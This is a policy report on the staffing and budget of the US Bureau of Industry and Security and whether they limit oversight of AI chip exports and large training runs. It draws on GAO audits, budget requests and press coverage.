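# Staffing and Budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security as a Limit on AI Compute Oversight

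## What the Bureau does and what compute oversight would require

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, licenses and polices exports of dual-use goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses. Its rules cover radars, aircraft parts, some firearms and, since October 2022, the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI). In fiscal year 2024, Congress gave this small agency $191 million and 585 positions to cover all of those goods, not only the chips.

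It is an open question whether this is enough to keep track of AI chips, and what more the government would need if it also wanted to know who is training very large AI models and on which machines. In this report, "compute oversight" covers both tasks.

### Why governments control chips

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. A training run is the computation that creates a model or trains it further. Its size is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes, each a single addition or multiplication. The largest runs take more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

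A developer also needs data, software and skilled people, but those are hard to stop at a border. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, that anyone who has it can easily copy. Engineers take their knowledge with them when they leave. A chip is a physical object that only a few factories can make, and it passes through customs and can't be copied the way a file can. US rules now reflect that difference. In November 2026 the Bureau dropped a control on model weights that it had never enforced and tightened its controls on chips, according to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) by the law firm Holland & Knight.

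One weakness in the argument is that the Bureau can know where a chip is without knowing who is using it. For example, a company in Beijing can rent computing power from a data centre in Malaysia without any chips entering China.

### The three working parts

Export Administration writes the rules and decides licence applications, and engineers and analysts do most of this work. According to BIS's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request*, the division also investigates whether imports threaten national security (the step before certain tariffs), surveys defence suppliers and oversees compliance with arms treaties. Its 218 positions must cover steel and aluminium as well as semiconductors.

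Export Enforcement looks for violations. It employs special agents (criminal investigators with law-enforcement powers), analysts in the United States, and export control officers abroad.

The Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services, which dates from 2022, examines foreign technology coming into the United States. It is best known for a January 2025 rule against Chinese and Russian hardware and software in internet-connected cars, and it has little to do with chip exports. *Export Controls* (2025), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, traced 104 of the 182 positions that the Bureau gained between 2013 and 2024 to this office. The Bureau's overall growth is therefore much larger than its growth in chip control.

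### One shipment, step by step

Suppose a server maker in California sells 200 AI servers, with eight chips in each, to a Malaysian-owned data centre.

Sellers first classify their own products. According to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), advanced AI chips and the servers that hold them generally fall under two entries on the Bureau's control list, 3A090 and 4A090. A seller who is unsure can ask Export Administration, which has 14 days to answer under BIS regulations.

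Next the seller works out whether the sale needs a licence. Shipments of these goods to Malaysia have needed one since November 2026, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States, in which case monthly reports are required instead. The same rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also requires a licence for sales anywhere in the world if the seller knows that the data centre will supply more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. In 16-bit arithmetic the limit is 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The 1,600 chips in this example could supply more than twice that. The seller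 therefore has to ask who the data centre's customers are, and Katten warn that if the data centre will not provide this information, the rule presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use.

The application then goes to a licensing officer in Export Administration. Under BIS regulations, the officer considers the item, its end use, the reliability of every party and any available intelligence. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may review any application they choose, and each recommends whether to approve, deny or return it.

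The review runs across several poorly integrated computer systems. The Bureau processes applications on an unclassified system and passes them to the other departments through a classified one, while background reports on foreign buyers are on a third site that few people at Defense and Energy can open. Officials told GAO that they had at times recommended denial just to start the formal dispute process, because that was how they could see the full file. More licensing officers would not fix this, because the problem lies in the information systems and in how the departments work together, although fixing those would also cost money.

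If the departments disagree, the case goes to an Operating Committee, whose chair the Secretary of Commerce appoints. A department that objects to the chair's decision can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to a board of cabinet secretaries and finally to the President. BIS's *Procedures for processing license applications* set a 90-day limit for resolving an application or referring it to the President.

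Once the exporter has a licence, it ships the goods. Export Enforcement can detain a suspicious shipment at this point, but for most shipments the Bureau relies on what the exporter has declared.

An end-use check may take place before a licence is issued or after the goods are delivered. Usually an export control officer does the check and visits the buyer to confirm that the business is genuine and that the goods are where they should be and are being used as the licence describes. If the officer cannot confirm this, the Bureau can put the buyer on its Unverified List, a public warning to other exporters.

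The November 2026 rule makes such a visit harder. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre that later begins renting computing power above the limit to a Chinese company needs authorisation at that point, even though no chip has moved. An officer can count servers, but finding out who is using them over a network would mean reading customer records and tracing ownership, perhaps through several shell companies. The officer would probably also need to know something about how cloud services allocate machines.

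When a check, a tip or an odd shipping record suggests diversion (the movement of goods to a buyer or country without authorisation), special agents investigate, sometimes alongside the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security. Criminal charges belong to the Department of Justice, but the Bureau can impose civil penalties itself. In February 2026 Applied Materials, a maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million, the legal maximum of twice the value of the transactions. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, in *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), the company's compliance staff had applied the wrong legal test to machines it assembled in South Korea. The company made the error in its own analysis at the start of the process, which no government official was checking.

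### Training runs at home

An American company that buys chips for a data centre in Texas is not exporting them, so it needs no export licence, and the Bureau has no reason under its export rules to ask what the company trains there. Overseeing training runs would therefore be new work for the Bureau.

The Bureau came close to taking on compute oversight. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from developers of the most capable models and from owners of large computing clusters. On 26 January 2024, the Bureau sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. On 11 September, it proposed replacing one-off surveys with a standing duty to report every quarter (Federal Register, 2024).

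Either of two thresholds would have triggered the duty:

- a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations;
- a cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training, and with network links faster than 300 gigabits per second.

A cluster at the second threshold, operating at its theoretical maximum, would complete a run at the first threshold in 10⁶ seconds, or between eleven and twelve days. Real clusters fall well short of their maximum, and at 40 per cent of it the run would take about four weeks. Such a cluster would hold around 100,000 H100 chips, more than a hundred times the computing power at which the 2026 export rule begins to apply. The domestic rule would have required a regulator to watch a few very large sites, while the export rule also covers clusters that fill only a small part of one data centre.

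A company above either threshold, or planning to cross one within six months, would have notified the Bureau by email. The Bureau would have replied with questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The questions had to cover the training work and its physical and digital security, who held the model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour. A company with nothing further to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

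The Bureau relied on the Defense Production Act as its legal basis, which lets the President gather information about the industries on which national defence depends. The Bureau already used this power for surveys, but the law firm Winston & Strawn pointed out in *Commerce Prepares For An AI Warfare Future* (2024) that nobody had to report anything until the Bureau sent out a questionnaire. The Act also allows inspection of records and premises, but the proposal did not use that power. Companies would have given written answers about themselves, and the Bureau would have had no routine means of checking them.

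The Bureau expected the survey to be a light burden on companies. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that all respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on it, which is less than three people working full time. For compute oversight, the Bureau's own staffing needs matter more, but the Federal Register notice does not estimate how many officials the Bureau would need to write the questions, read the answers and judge whether a red-team result was alarming.

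The proposal never took effect. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents, still listed it as unfinished that November. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, and no final rule appears to have followed. The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but did not change the Defense Production Act. A change of policy therefore seems to have stopped the reporting scheme before anyone could learn whether the Bureau had the staff to run it.

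### Reading the budget and staff figures

The President requests funding for the Bureau each year, but Congress decides by law how much to provide. For fiscal year 2026, BIS requested $303 million, an increase of $112 million over 2024. Congress added $44 million, according to Miller & Chevalier. When Congress doesn't pass a full budget in time, it can pass a continuing resolution, which keeps agencies running at roughly the previous year's level, as it did for the Bureau in 2025. The Bureau's requests can also understate what it needs. Officials told GAO that they often cut their staffing requests substantially to fit legal limits on spending.

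A funded position is a job that the budget pays for, whether or not anyone holds it. Of the 585 positions in 2024, 52 were vacant at the end of the year, leaving 533 filled. Budget documents also count "full-time equivalents", which measure working time, so someone who joins halfway through the year counts as half. A new special agent needs training before taking on a full caseload, so even a filled job may add little at first.

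### What would count as evidence of a capacity limit

Some of the Bureau's failures to act resulted from policy decisions that more agents would not have changed. In late 2025, trade negotiations with China led it to suspend a rule extending its restrictions to companies owned by blacklisted firms. In March 2026, the administration withdrew a draft rule on chip exports, and a former official told Reuters that the likely reason was disagreement within the administration (Freifeld, 2026). The Bureau described the November 2026 rule in a press release as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026).

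Limits on the Bureau's legal authority can also obstruct compute oversight. The Bureau had long advised that its export rules did not cover renting out computing power, and it supported a bill that would let it regulate such rentals, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It then issued the 2026 rule although the bill had not become law, so the rule could be challenged in court.

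The causes are also hard to separate. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. This policy choice adds work, because an official can refuse an application faster on a presumption than on its merits. One condition in the Federal Register text caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States, and someone has to verify those figures. The cause of slow licensing is just as hard to isolate. Miller & Chevalier connect the delays of 2025 and early 2026 with staff turnover and a long government shutdown, "among other factors".

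The clearest evidence of a capacity limit would be work that the Bureau has the legal power to do and its political superiors want done, but that goes undone for lack of people or skills, such as leads that no agent has time to follow or checks that no officer is near enough to make. The case would be stronger still if output rose when staff arrived while the rules stayed the same. This is difficult to test because the Bureau's records give the number of licences and checks but not the hours or staff that each one takes, and GAO found that its last agency-wide workforce plan dated from 2016. The question is therefore what the Bureau would have caught, checked or decided differently with more people, or people with other skills, under the law and policy of the time.

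## Budget records: what was requested, appropriated and withheld

Congress raised the Bureau's annual funding from about $94 million in fiscal year 2013 to $235 million in 2026. For 2027 the President has asked for $450 million, which would nearly double it. Fiscal year 2027 began on 1 October 2026, but in early December the Bureau was still funded at the 2026 rate under a temporary law.

The table shows enacted funding for selected years, in millions of dollars. For 2026 and 2027 it also shows what the President and the two congressional appropriations committees proposed.

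| Fiscal year | President's request | House committee | Senate committee | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | – | – | – | about 94 |
| 2022 | – | – | – | 141, plus 22 in emergency Ukraine funding |
| 2024 | – | – | – | 191 |
| 2025 | – | – | – | 191, of which the White House withheld 20 |
| 2026 | 303 | 303 | 211 | 235 |
| 2027 | 450 | 450 | 414.2 | no full-year law by 3 December 2026 |

### Growth up to 2024

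According to GAO, the Bureau's funding rose by $97 million, or 104 per cent, between 2013 and 2024. After inflation, the increase was $66 million, or 52 per cent. Congress cancelled $8.2 million of the Bureau's money in 2013, which lowered the starting point. Without that cut, the increase before inflation would have been about 87 per cent.

About $58 million of the budget increase came in 2022 and 2023, and $39 million came in the other nine years. Some of the money was temporary. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Congress gave the Bureau an extra $22 million to spend by September 2024. The Bureau used part of this to create 57 temporary jobs, then moved 56 of the people into vacant permanent ones, so their pay became a lasting cost to the regular budget.

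In 2024, Export Enforcement received $86 million of BIS's $191 million budget, and Export Administration received $74 million. The remaining $31 million went to management and to the office that examines foreign technology entering the United States. BIS divides its budget by office, not by product, so its accounts don't show how much it spends on controlling chips.

The Bureau used nearly all the money available to it in 2024. It began the year with about $10 million left over from earlier years, committed $200 million and ended with less than $2 million. At an average cost of $327,000 per position, that remainder would have paid for about six more people, too few to fill the Bureau's 52 vacancies.

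### The $20 million withheld in 2025

For 2025, Congress again gave the Bureau $191 million, but labelled $20 million of it as emergency spending. The label lets Congress exceed its own legal spending caps, but the money becomes available only if the President agrees that it is for an emergency. On 24 March 2025, President Trump agreed to only some of the emergency items in the funding law, leaving out the Bureau's $20 million.

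Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* reported objections from both parties. Susan Collins and Patty Murray, the Republican chair and Democratic vice chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, challenged the administration's authority to accept only part of the emergency money and complained that they had learned of the decision from the press. Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House committee, argued that the law required the President to accept all of the money or none of it. She added that the White House budget director, Russell Vought, had applied the law that way when he held the same post in Trump's first term.

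The $20 million was 10.5 per cent of the Bureau's budget, enough to fund about 60 positions at average cost. Elizabeth Warren and five other Democratic senators predicted that the loss would weaken enforcement and asked the budget office to describe the expected effects. It is not clear from the public record how many jobs or investigations the Bureau lost.

The money seems to have still been missing that summer. Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025) gave the proposed increase for 2026 as both $112 million over the enacted level and $132 million. The larger figure fits a starting point of $171 million, the 2025 budget without the emergency money. GAO issued a legal decision on the President's partial approval, *Application of the Antideficiency Act*, on 17 November 2026, more than a year after fiscal year 2025 ended.

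The administration's request for 2026, sent to Congress in May 2025, proposed funding the Bureau's whole budget without the emergency label. Within about two months, the White House had withheld $20 million from the Bureau and asked Congress to give it $112 million more. Congress had appropriated the $20 million, so any shortage that withholding it caused in 2025 was the President's choice.

### What Congress gave for 2026

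The 2026 request focused mainly on enforcement. The Bureau sought $106 million for 226 more enforcement positions, 193 of them for special agents, and $6 million for 19 engineers and other technical staff.

The House committee backed the full $303 million. The Senate committee proposed $211 million, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025). Congress settled on $235 million, which gave the Bureau 39 per cent of the increase it had sought.

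Most of that increase went to Export Enforcement. In his July 2026 written testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget*, the Bureau's head, Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler (2026), said the division had a 2026 budget of $122 million and 299 positions. That is $36 million and 52 positions more than in 2024. Enforcement got about a third of the extra money it had asked for but less than a quarter of the extra positions, perhaps because pay rises and other costs of existing staff used up some of the money.

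### The 2027 request

For 2027 the Bureau asked for $215 million more than it received in 2026. Kessler broke down most of the increase:

- Export Enforcement would grow from $122 million to $301 million and from 299 positions to 669.
- Enforcement officials stationed overseas would increase from 25 to 65.
- Export Administration would receive $11.7 million for 38 engineers and technical experts, who would support enforcement with technical assessments and licensing determinations.
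- Export Administration would also receive $20 million for Section 232 investigations, the import inquiries that can lead to tariffs.
- The office that examines foreign technology entering the country would get no increase.

Enforcement accounts for 83 per cent of the new money. The law firm Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* describes the request as focused "almost entirely on enforcement rather than licensing support". Tariff investigations would receive more new money than the engineers. None of the increases Kessler listed is for overseeing training runs in the United States.

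The 370 new enforcement positions consist of 290 agents, 57 people to generate leads and help prosecute cases, and 23 support specialists. The 40 additional overseas posts are presumably among them. The number of people now abroad is uncertain. The Bureau had 12 export control officers overseas in 2025, and *The Atlantic* still put the number of agents abroad at about a dozen in November 2026, according to RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026). Kessler's figure of 25 may include unfilled posts or other kinds of staff.

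Published accounts of the request differ on what its figure of 1,077 positions means. Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*, a law-firm note, describes them as an addition to the Bureau's staff. Sheppard Mullin and *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* give 1,077 as the number of positions requested, and the arithmetic supports reading it as the total. Kessler named 408 new positions, which would leave about 670 existing ones, a plausible size for an agency that had 585 positions in 2024 and grew in 2026. If the Bureau were adding 1,077 people, it would have $200,000 for each, less than half of what it expects to pay for a new enforcement position.

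The other disagreement is over the enforcement budget. Torres (2026), in *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, puts it at about $255 million, while Kessler puts it at $301 million. Kessler's figure is probably the total, and Torres's the part that the government classes as defence-related. The Bureau's 2026 request had a similar gap, with $192 million for enforcement in total and $158 million in a separate table of defence-related spending. The defence-related share was 82 per cent in that request and, on this reading, is 85 per cent in the 2027 request.

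### The cost of each new position

Dividing the $179 million increase for enforcement by 370 positions gives about $484,000 each. The same calculation for other increases gives the following:

| Increase | Added money ($ million) | Added positions | Cost per added position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement, 2026 request | 106 | 226 | $469,000 |
| Enforcement, actual change from 2024 to 2026 | 36 | 52 | $693,000 |
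| Enforcement, 2027 request | 179 | 370 | $484,000 |
| Engineers and technical staff, 2026 request | 6 | 19 | $316,000 |
| Engineers and technical staff, 2027 request | 11.7 | 38 | $308,000 |

The $484,000 is much more than a salary and probably also covers benefits, training, office space, secure computers, travel and equipment. The law that funds the Bureau lets it spend the same money on law-enforcement vehicles, rewards for informants and medical cover for the families of staff posted abroad. Overseas posts are probably the most expensive.

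Some of this spending would happen only once. In its 2026 request, the Bureau expected its 226 new enforcement positions to provide 176 full-time equivalents in the first year, because people would start at different times. The request therefore allowed about $602,000 per full-time equivalent. One likely reason for the high figure is that a new agent needs a car and a computer even if they start late in the year.

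A reasonable estimate of the first-year cost of a new position is $484,000, but multiplying it by ten would probably overstate the cost of employing someone for ten years. The average cost of all enforcement positions in 2024, old and new, was $348,000. That may be closer to the annual cost of keeping an investigator, although pay has risen since.

### The 2027 bills and the December deadline

The House Appropriations Committee backed the full $450 million for 2027 in a bill that cuts the Department of Commerce as a whole by 8.8 per cent, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*.

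*Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026), the draft that the Senate Appropriations Committee published on 12 November 2026, would give the Bureau $414,189,000. This is $179.2 million more than in 2026, almost exactly the increase the Bureau wanted for enforcement. Senators may have meant to fund the enforcement staff and leave out the engineers and tariff investigations, but the text does not divide the money among the Bureau's offices.

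Neither bill has become law. President Trump signed a continuing resolution on 2 September that funds the government until 11 December. By 30 November the House had passed three of the 12 annual spending bills and the Senate none, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. Funding beyond 11 December was still unresolved on 3 December, when The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026) reported that betting-market odds implied a 17.5 per cent chance of a shutdown.

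Another continuing resolution was the most likely outcome. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported that Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Appropriations Committee, expected one lasting until February or March. The White House suggested 31 March, halfway through the fiscal year.

If the Bureau stays at the 2026 rate until then, the shortfall against the Senate committee's figure is simple to calculate:

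- half of $414.2 million is $207.1 million;
- half of $235 million is $117.5 million;
- the difference is about $90 million.

The difference from the House committee's figure would be $107.5 million. The 72 days from 1 October to 11 December alone account for about $35 million of the gap with the Senate figure.

The Bureau could still receive that money. If Congress passed the Senate's figure in April, the Bureau would receive the full $414 million for the year, less what it had already spent. It would then have six months to begin recruiting and training hundreds of people. The Senate text lets the Bureau keep $94 million for as long as it needs, which would reduce the pressure to spend everything by September. A delay in hiring is more certain, because the Bureau can't safely promise jobs based on a bill that might not pass. If Congress extended the 2026 rate for the whole year, as it did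 with the previous year's rate in 2025, the Bureau would receive none of the $179 million.

In a continuing resolution, Congress can make exceptions, known as anomalies, for programmes that need more than the previous year's rate of funding. The White House sent Congress a 12-page list of requested anomalies in November. The requests described in Rosenberg's *White House Sends Congress ‘Anomalies’ Requests for Stopgap Funding* (2026) and the law firm Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) include missile defence, submarines, a Moon programme and wildfire suppression, but neither source mentions the Bureau.

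A budget deadlock unrelated to export controls is delaying the Bureau's expansion. The law firm Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) attributes the deadlock to disagreements over total defence and domestic spending and over money for the war in Iran. Democrats will control both chambers from 3 January 2027, and some want to delay the full-year bills until they have more say over them.

### Who wants more money, and why Congress has given less

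Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that his investigators had "more cases and leads than they can handle" and that the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". Literally, that means at least 100 times its present size, while the budget request would increase the unit's positions by a factor of 2.2.

Outside the administration, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) also urged Congress to provide the full 2027 increase. In its letter, ARI (2026) argued that smugglers had moved billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China and that stopping them would require more officers and better computer systems. The group had also objected when the White House withheld the $20 million in 2025.

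Democrats have also supported a larger budget. At a 2025 hearing covered by Axios, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove backed more money for the Bureau but complained that the administration's budget would also cut research funding. The National Science Foundation's budget for chip research would fall by 54 per cent. The House committee approved its 2027 bill by only 32 votes to 28, according to *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). But in their summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies*, the committee's Democrats criticised the bill's cuts to science, legal aid and gun enforcement and did not object to the Bureau's $450 million.

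Despite this support, Congress has provided less than the Bureau wanted, and the reason is not obvious. A shortage of money overall does not explain the Senate committee's lower figure for 2027. Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* puts the Senate bill at $81.1 billion, compared with $77.3 billion for the House bill. Senators gave the National Science Foundation $1.8 billion more than the House committee did, and the agency that promotes American exports $170 million more. They seem to have preferred to protect a wider range of programmes, and the Bureau had to compete with those programmes for money.

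The Bureau may also have justified its budget requests poorly. GAO found that the Bureau could not document how it had arrived at the number of positions in its annual requests.

RedState, a conservative news site, relayed a report in *The Atlantic* that the Commerce Department had assigned Bureau agents to guard Secretary Howard Lutnick after members of his regular security team quit. Former officials said that three or four agents usually served at a time, out of fewer than 200 in the Bureau. The department confirmed the temporary assignments and cited serious threats against Lutnick. RedState argued that before funding more agents, Congress should find out how long these agents were away from their investigations and whether any cases suffered. The diversion was small, at perhaps 2 per cent of agents, but it was the department's decision and was unrelated to how much Congress had appropriated.

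### Whether agents pay for themselves

In April 2026 Lutnick made a financial argument for hiring, telling a House subcommittee that Bureau agents fine companies and "make way, way more revenue" for the country, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS*. At $484,000 per position, a new agent would have to bring in about $1.5 million a year to return three times the cost, and $4.8 million to return ten times.

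In its 2026 request, the Bureau said that each special agent had generated more than $3.3 million a year in penalties since 2012, nearly seven times the cost of a new position. The request doesn't list the cases behind this average. At that rate, even 100 agents would have generated about $4 billion over 12 years, but the two large settlements named in the request, with the Chinese telecoms company ZTE and the disk-drive maker Seagate, total about $1.5 billion. The average may include money from cases that the Bureau worked on with other agencies.

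Kessler put total penalties at $16 million in 2024, less than a fifth of the enforcement budget, and $324 million in 2025, nearly four times the budget. Over the two years, penalties came to about twice the cost of enforcement. The Bureau had no more money for agents in 2025 than in 2024, so a larger workforce can't explain the increase. A few large settlements can determine whether a year's penalties fall far short of the enforcement budget or far exceed it.

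This makes it hard to predict how much revenue the next 290 agents would bring in. They might finish large cases that now lack an investigator, or they might spend most of their time on smugglers who trade through shell companies and have little money to pay a fine. Stopping those smugglers could matter more for keeping track of chips than a large settlement with an established manufacturer. If the department judged agents by revenue, they would have a reason to pursue the manufacturer instead.

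The Bureau cannot spend the fines. The Senate text lets it keep payments for "materials or services" that it provides, but has no provision for keeping penalties. The same bill lets the International Trade Administration keep $12 million in fees by exempting it from section 3302 of title 31, which generally requires agencies to hand over the money they receive to the Treasury. The Bureau has no such exemption for its civil penalties, which go to the Treasury, and most federal criminal fines go into a fund for victims of crime. Large penalties may still help Lutnick persuade Congress to pay for more agents.

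## Audits and staffing data: how many people, doing what, with what expertise

At the end of fiscal year 2024 the Bureau employed 533 people. By spring 2026 it had about 430, although Congress had raised its budget by 23 per cent in the meantime. Public records show fairly well which offices gained and lost staff, but they give far less detail about how many remaining employees understand AI chips, data centres or machine learning.

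### Where the positions went

GAO's June 2025 audit is the most detailed public account of the Bureau's workforce. Charles Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, requested the audit, which took 16 months. The auditors checked the staffing figures in the Bureau's budget submissions against its internal data, examined 15 measures of workload and performance, and interviewed officials at the Bureau and at the Departments of Defense, Energy and State.

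The table shows funded positions by office. "Supply-chain office" means the Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services. The figures for other management are the total minus the three named offices.

| Office | 2013 | 2024 | Change | Vacant at end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export Administration | 217 | 218 | +1 | 14 |
| Export Enforcement | 171 | 247 | +76 | 19 |
| Supply-chain office | 0 | 104 | +104 | 18 |
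| Other management | 15 | 16 | +1 | 1 |
| Total | 403 | 585 | +182 | 52 |

The three offices had similar numbers of vacancies, which GAO describes as evenly spread. But the supply-chain office is much smaller than the other two, and 17 per cent of its positions were empty, compared with 6 per cent in Export Administration and 8 per cent in Export Enforcement. Filling every vacancy in those two divisions would have added 33 people, or about 7 per cent of their positions, so unfilled jobs were a fairly small part of any shortage in 2024.

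Export Administration had almost the same number of positions in 2024 as in 2013, while the licence applications it processed rose by 53 per cent, from 24,782 in 2013 to 37,943 in 2023. Applications per position rose from about 114 to 174 over those ten years. Requests to classify a product fell by 34 per cent, and reviews of which agency controls a product fell by 84 per cent. The total of licence applications, these two kinds of work, and rulings on whether a transaction needed a licence rose by 34 per cent. This total counts every file equally, but an application to ship AI servers to an unfamiliar data centre probably takes far longer than a routine classification.

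Positions in Export Enforcement rose by 44 per cent between 2013 and 2024, and end-use checks rose by 46 per cent between 2013 and 2023. This is what one would expect if staffing limited the number of checks. But new controls on Russia and China also gave the division more to check in those years, so it is impossible to tell from these figures how much of the increase in checks came from the extra staff.

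### Nobody has measured the need

An agency can work out how many people it needs by listing its activities, counting how often each occurs and measuring how long each takes. The Bureau last did this for all its work in 2016, in an assessment meant to guide its budgets from 2018 to 2022. GAO found no mention of the assessment in budget requests after 2017. Officials couldn't confirm whether anyone had used it, because the employees who had worked on it were gone.

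The Bureau has published nothing that shows whether an average licence application takes four hours of staff time or eight, two figures invented here for illustration. If an employee works 1,700 hours a year, the 37,943 applications of 2023 would need about 89 people at four hours each and about 179 at eight. The higher number is most of Export Administration, which also has to write rules and investigate imports.

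There have been two partial attempts to assess the Bureau's staffing needs since 2016. In 2021 the consulting firm Deloitte estimated the workload and staffing of the new supply-chain office, but its study did not cover licensing or enforcement. In March 2024 an assessment by a Department of Commerce policy office called for more enforcement staff and technical experts. The Bureau told GAO that the proposed staff numbers were based on a staffing model, but when GAO asked for the underlying analysis, the material it received did not include the model. GAO left the numbers out of its report because the Bureau called them highly preliminary.

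GAO recommended a long-term workforce plan, and the department agreed. But in December 2025, the department told GAO that it did not plan to respond further to this or the audit's other three recommendations. GAO still listed all four as open in April 2026.

This leaves the size of the shortage unknown. GAO's criticism would hold even if the Bureau had more people than it needed, although the growth in licence applications makes that unlikely.

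The caseload comparison in the 2026 budget request is the nearest thing to a public staffing standard. According to BIS, its field agents handled an average of 23 cases each, while agents doing similar work at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations usually had between six and ten. (Elsewhere, the request gives the BIS average as 26 cases, plus 19 leads.) BIS had about 150 criminal investigators and wanted 193 more. Dividing the existing cases among 343 agents would give each about ten, the top of the range at the other agencies. An average of six would require about 575 agents.

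These numbers support the claim that agents are overloaded, but they are a weak guide to how many to hire. A case against a large manufacturer counts the same as a case against a one-person trading company. New agents would also open cases from leads that nobody has followed up, so the average caseload would fall more slowly than if the existing cases were divided among more agents.

The Bureau requested too few technical staff to meet its stated goal. Export Administration had 33 technical staff supporting the 150 investigators, a ratio of about one to 4.5. The Bureau wanted 19 more to keep the ratio similar as the number of agents grew. But with 52 technical staff and 343 agents, the ratio would have been one to 6.6. Keeping the original ratio would have required adding about 42 technical staff, more than twice as many as the Bureau requested.

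### Departures since January 2025

Bloomberg's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026), reprinted in Transport Topics as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, gives two similar figures for staff losses, one for Export Administration and one for the whole Bureau. Reporters checked LinkedIn profiles and the Bureau's website, interviewed people who knew of the changes, and concluded that nearly a fifth of Export Administration's 218 employees had left. The article cites the federal Office of Personnel Management for the other figure, a fall of 101 employees, or 19 per cent, across the Bureau since 2024.

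The other figure comes from a July 2026 letter by Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, who wrote that the Department of Commerce had lost "roughly 20%" of its staff and that this had contributed to delays at the Bureau (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Her source, GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2026), reports 9,521 departures from the whole department in 2025, or 21.0 per cent of its average workforce. GAO has no separate figure for the Bureau.

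Warren's number therefore covers the whole department, and it counts everyone who left without subtracting those who joined. The department's workforce fell from 48,804 to 42,084 in 2025, a net loss of 14 per cent. The Bureau's 19 per cent is also a net loss, so the Bureau seems to have shrunk more than the department, although the two periods don't match exactly. Warren asked the Bureau to report by 12 August how many of its employees had left and how many it had replaced.

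The losses were uneven. About half of the supply-chain office's roughly 85 people had left, according to Bloomberg's source. Adding the nearly one-fifth of Export Administration's staff who had left gives about 80 departures, which suggests that Export Enforcement lost a smaller share of its staff. The sum is rough because the Bureau also hired some people. Still, the supply-chain office accounted for most of the Bureau's growth up to 2024 and seems to account for a large part of its decline since. The number of people working on chip exports has probably fallen by a smaller percentage than the Bureau's total staff.

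Ten of the 12 most senior jobs in Export Administration had changed hands since the start of 2025, some more than once. At least 13 senior officials left, nine of whom had served for a decade or more under presidents of both parties. Among them was the director responsible for semiconductor licensing. At least 15 licensing officers had also left. Licensing officers were already in short supply in February 2025, according to two industry officials quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses* (2025).

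Matthew Borman, who had spent more than 30 years at the department, and Eileen Albanese, who ran the office that controls exports on national security grounds, left within weeks of the change of administration. On the enforcement side, Kevin Kurland left after 28 years, and Dan Clutch, a former acting director of the investigators' office, went to Caterpillar, according to Business Standard's *Trump admin pushes out official whose unit banned Chinese vehicles*. The top career posts in both divisions were vacant in November 2026, according to a register of senior federal employees cited in CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*.

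Accounts differ on why people left. Former officials told CBS News that political leaders had forced out respected experts and that Kessler insisted on approving even minor decisions. A person familiar with the Bureau's operations told Bloomberg that many of those who left were disgruntled and did not want to change how they worked. Nearly all of these people spoke anonymously, and some had reason to be bitter or defensive. Some departures were ordinary, such as that of Karen NiesVogel, who had directed the office that serves exporters and had long planned to retire.

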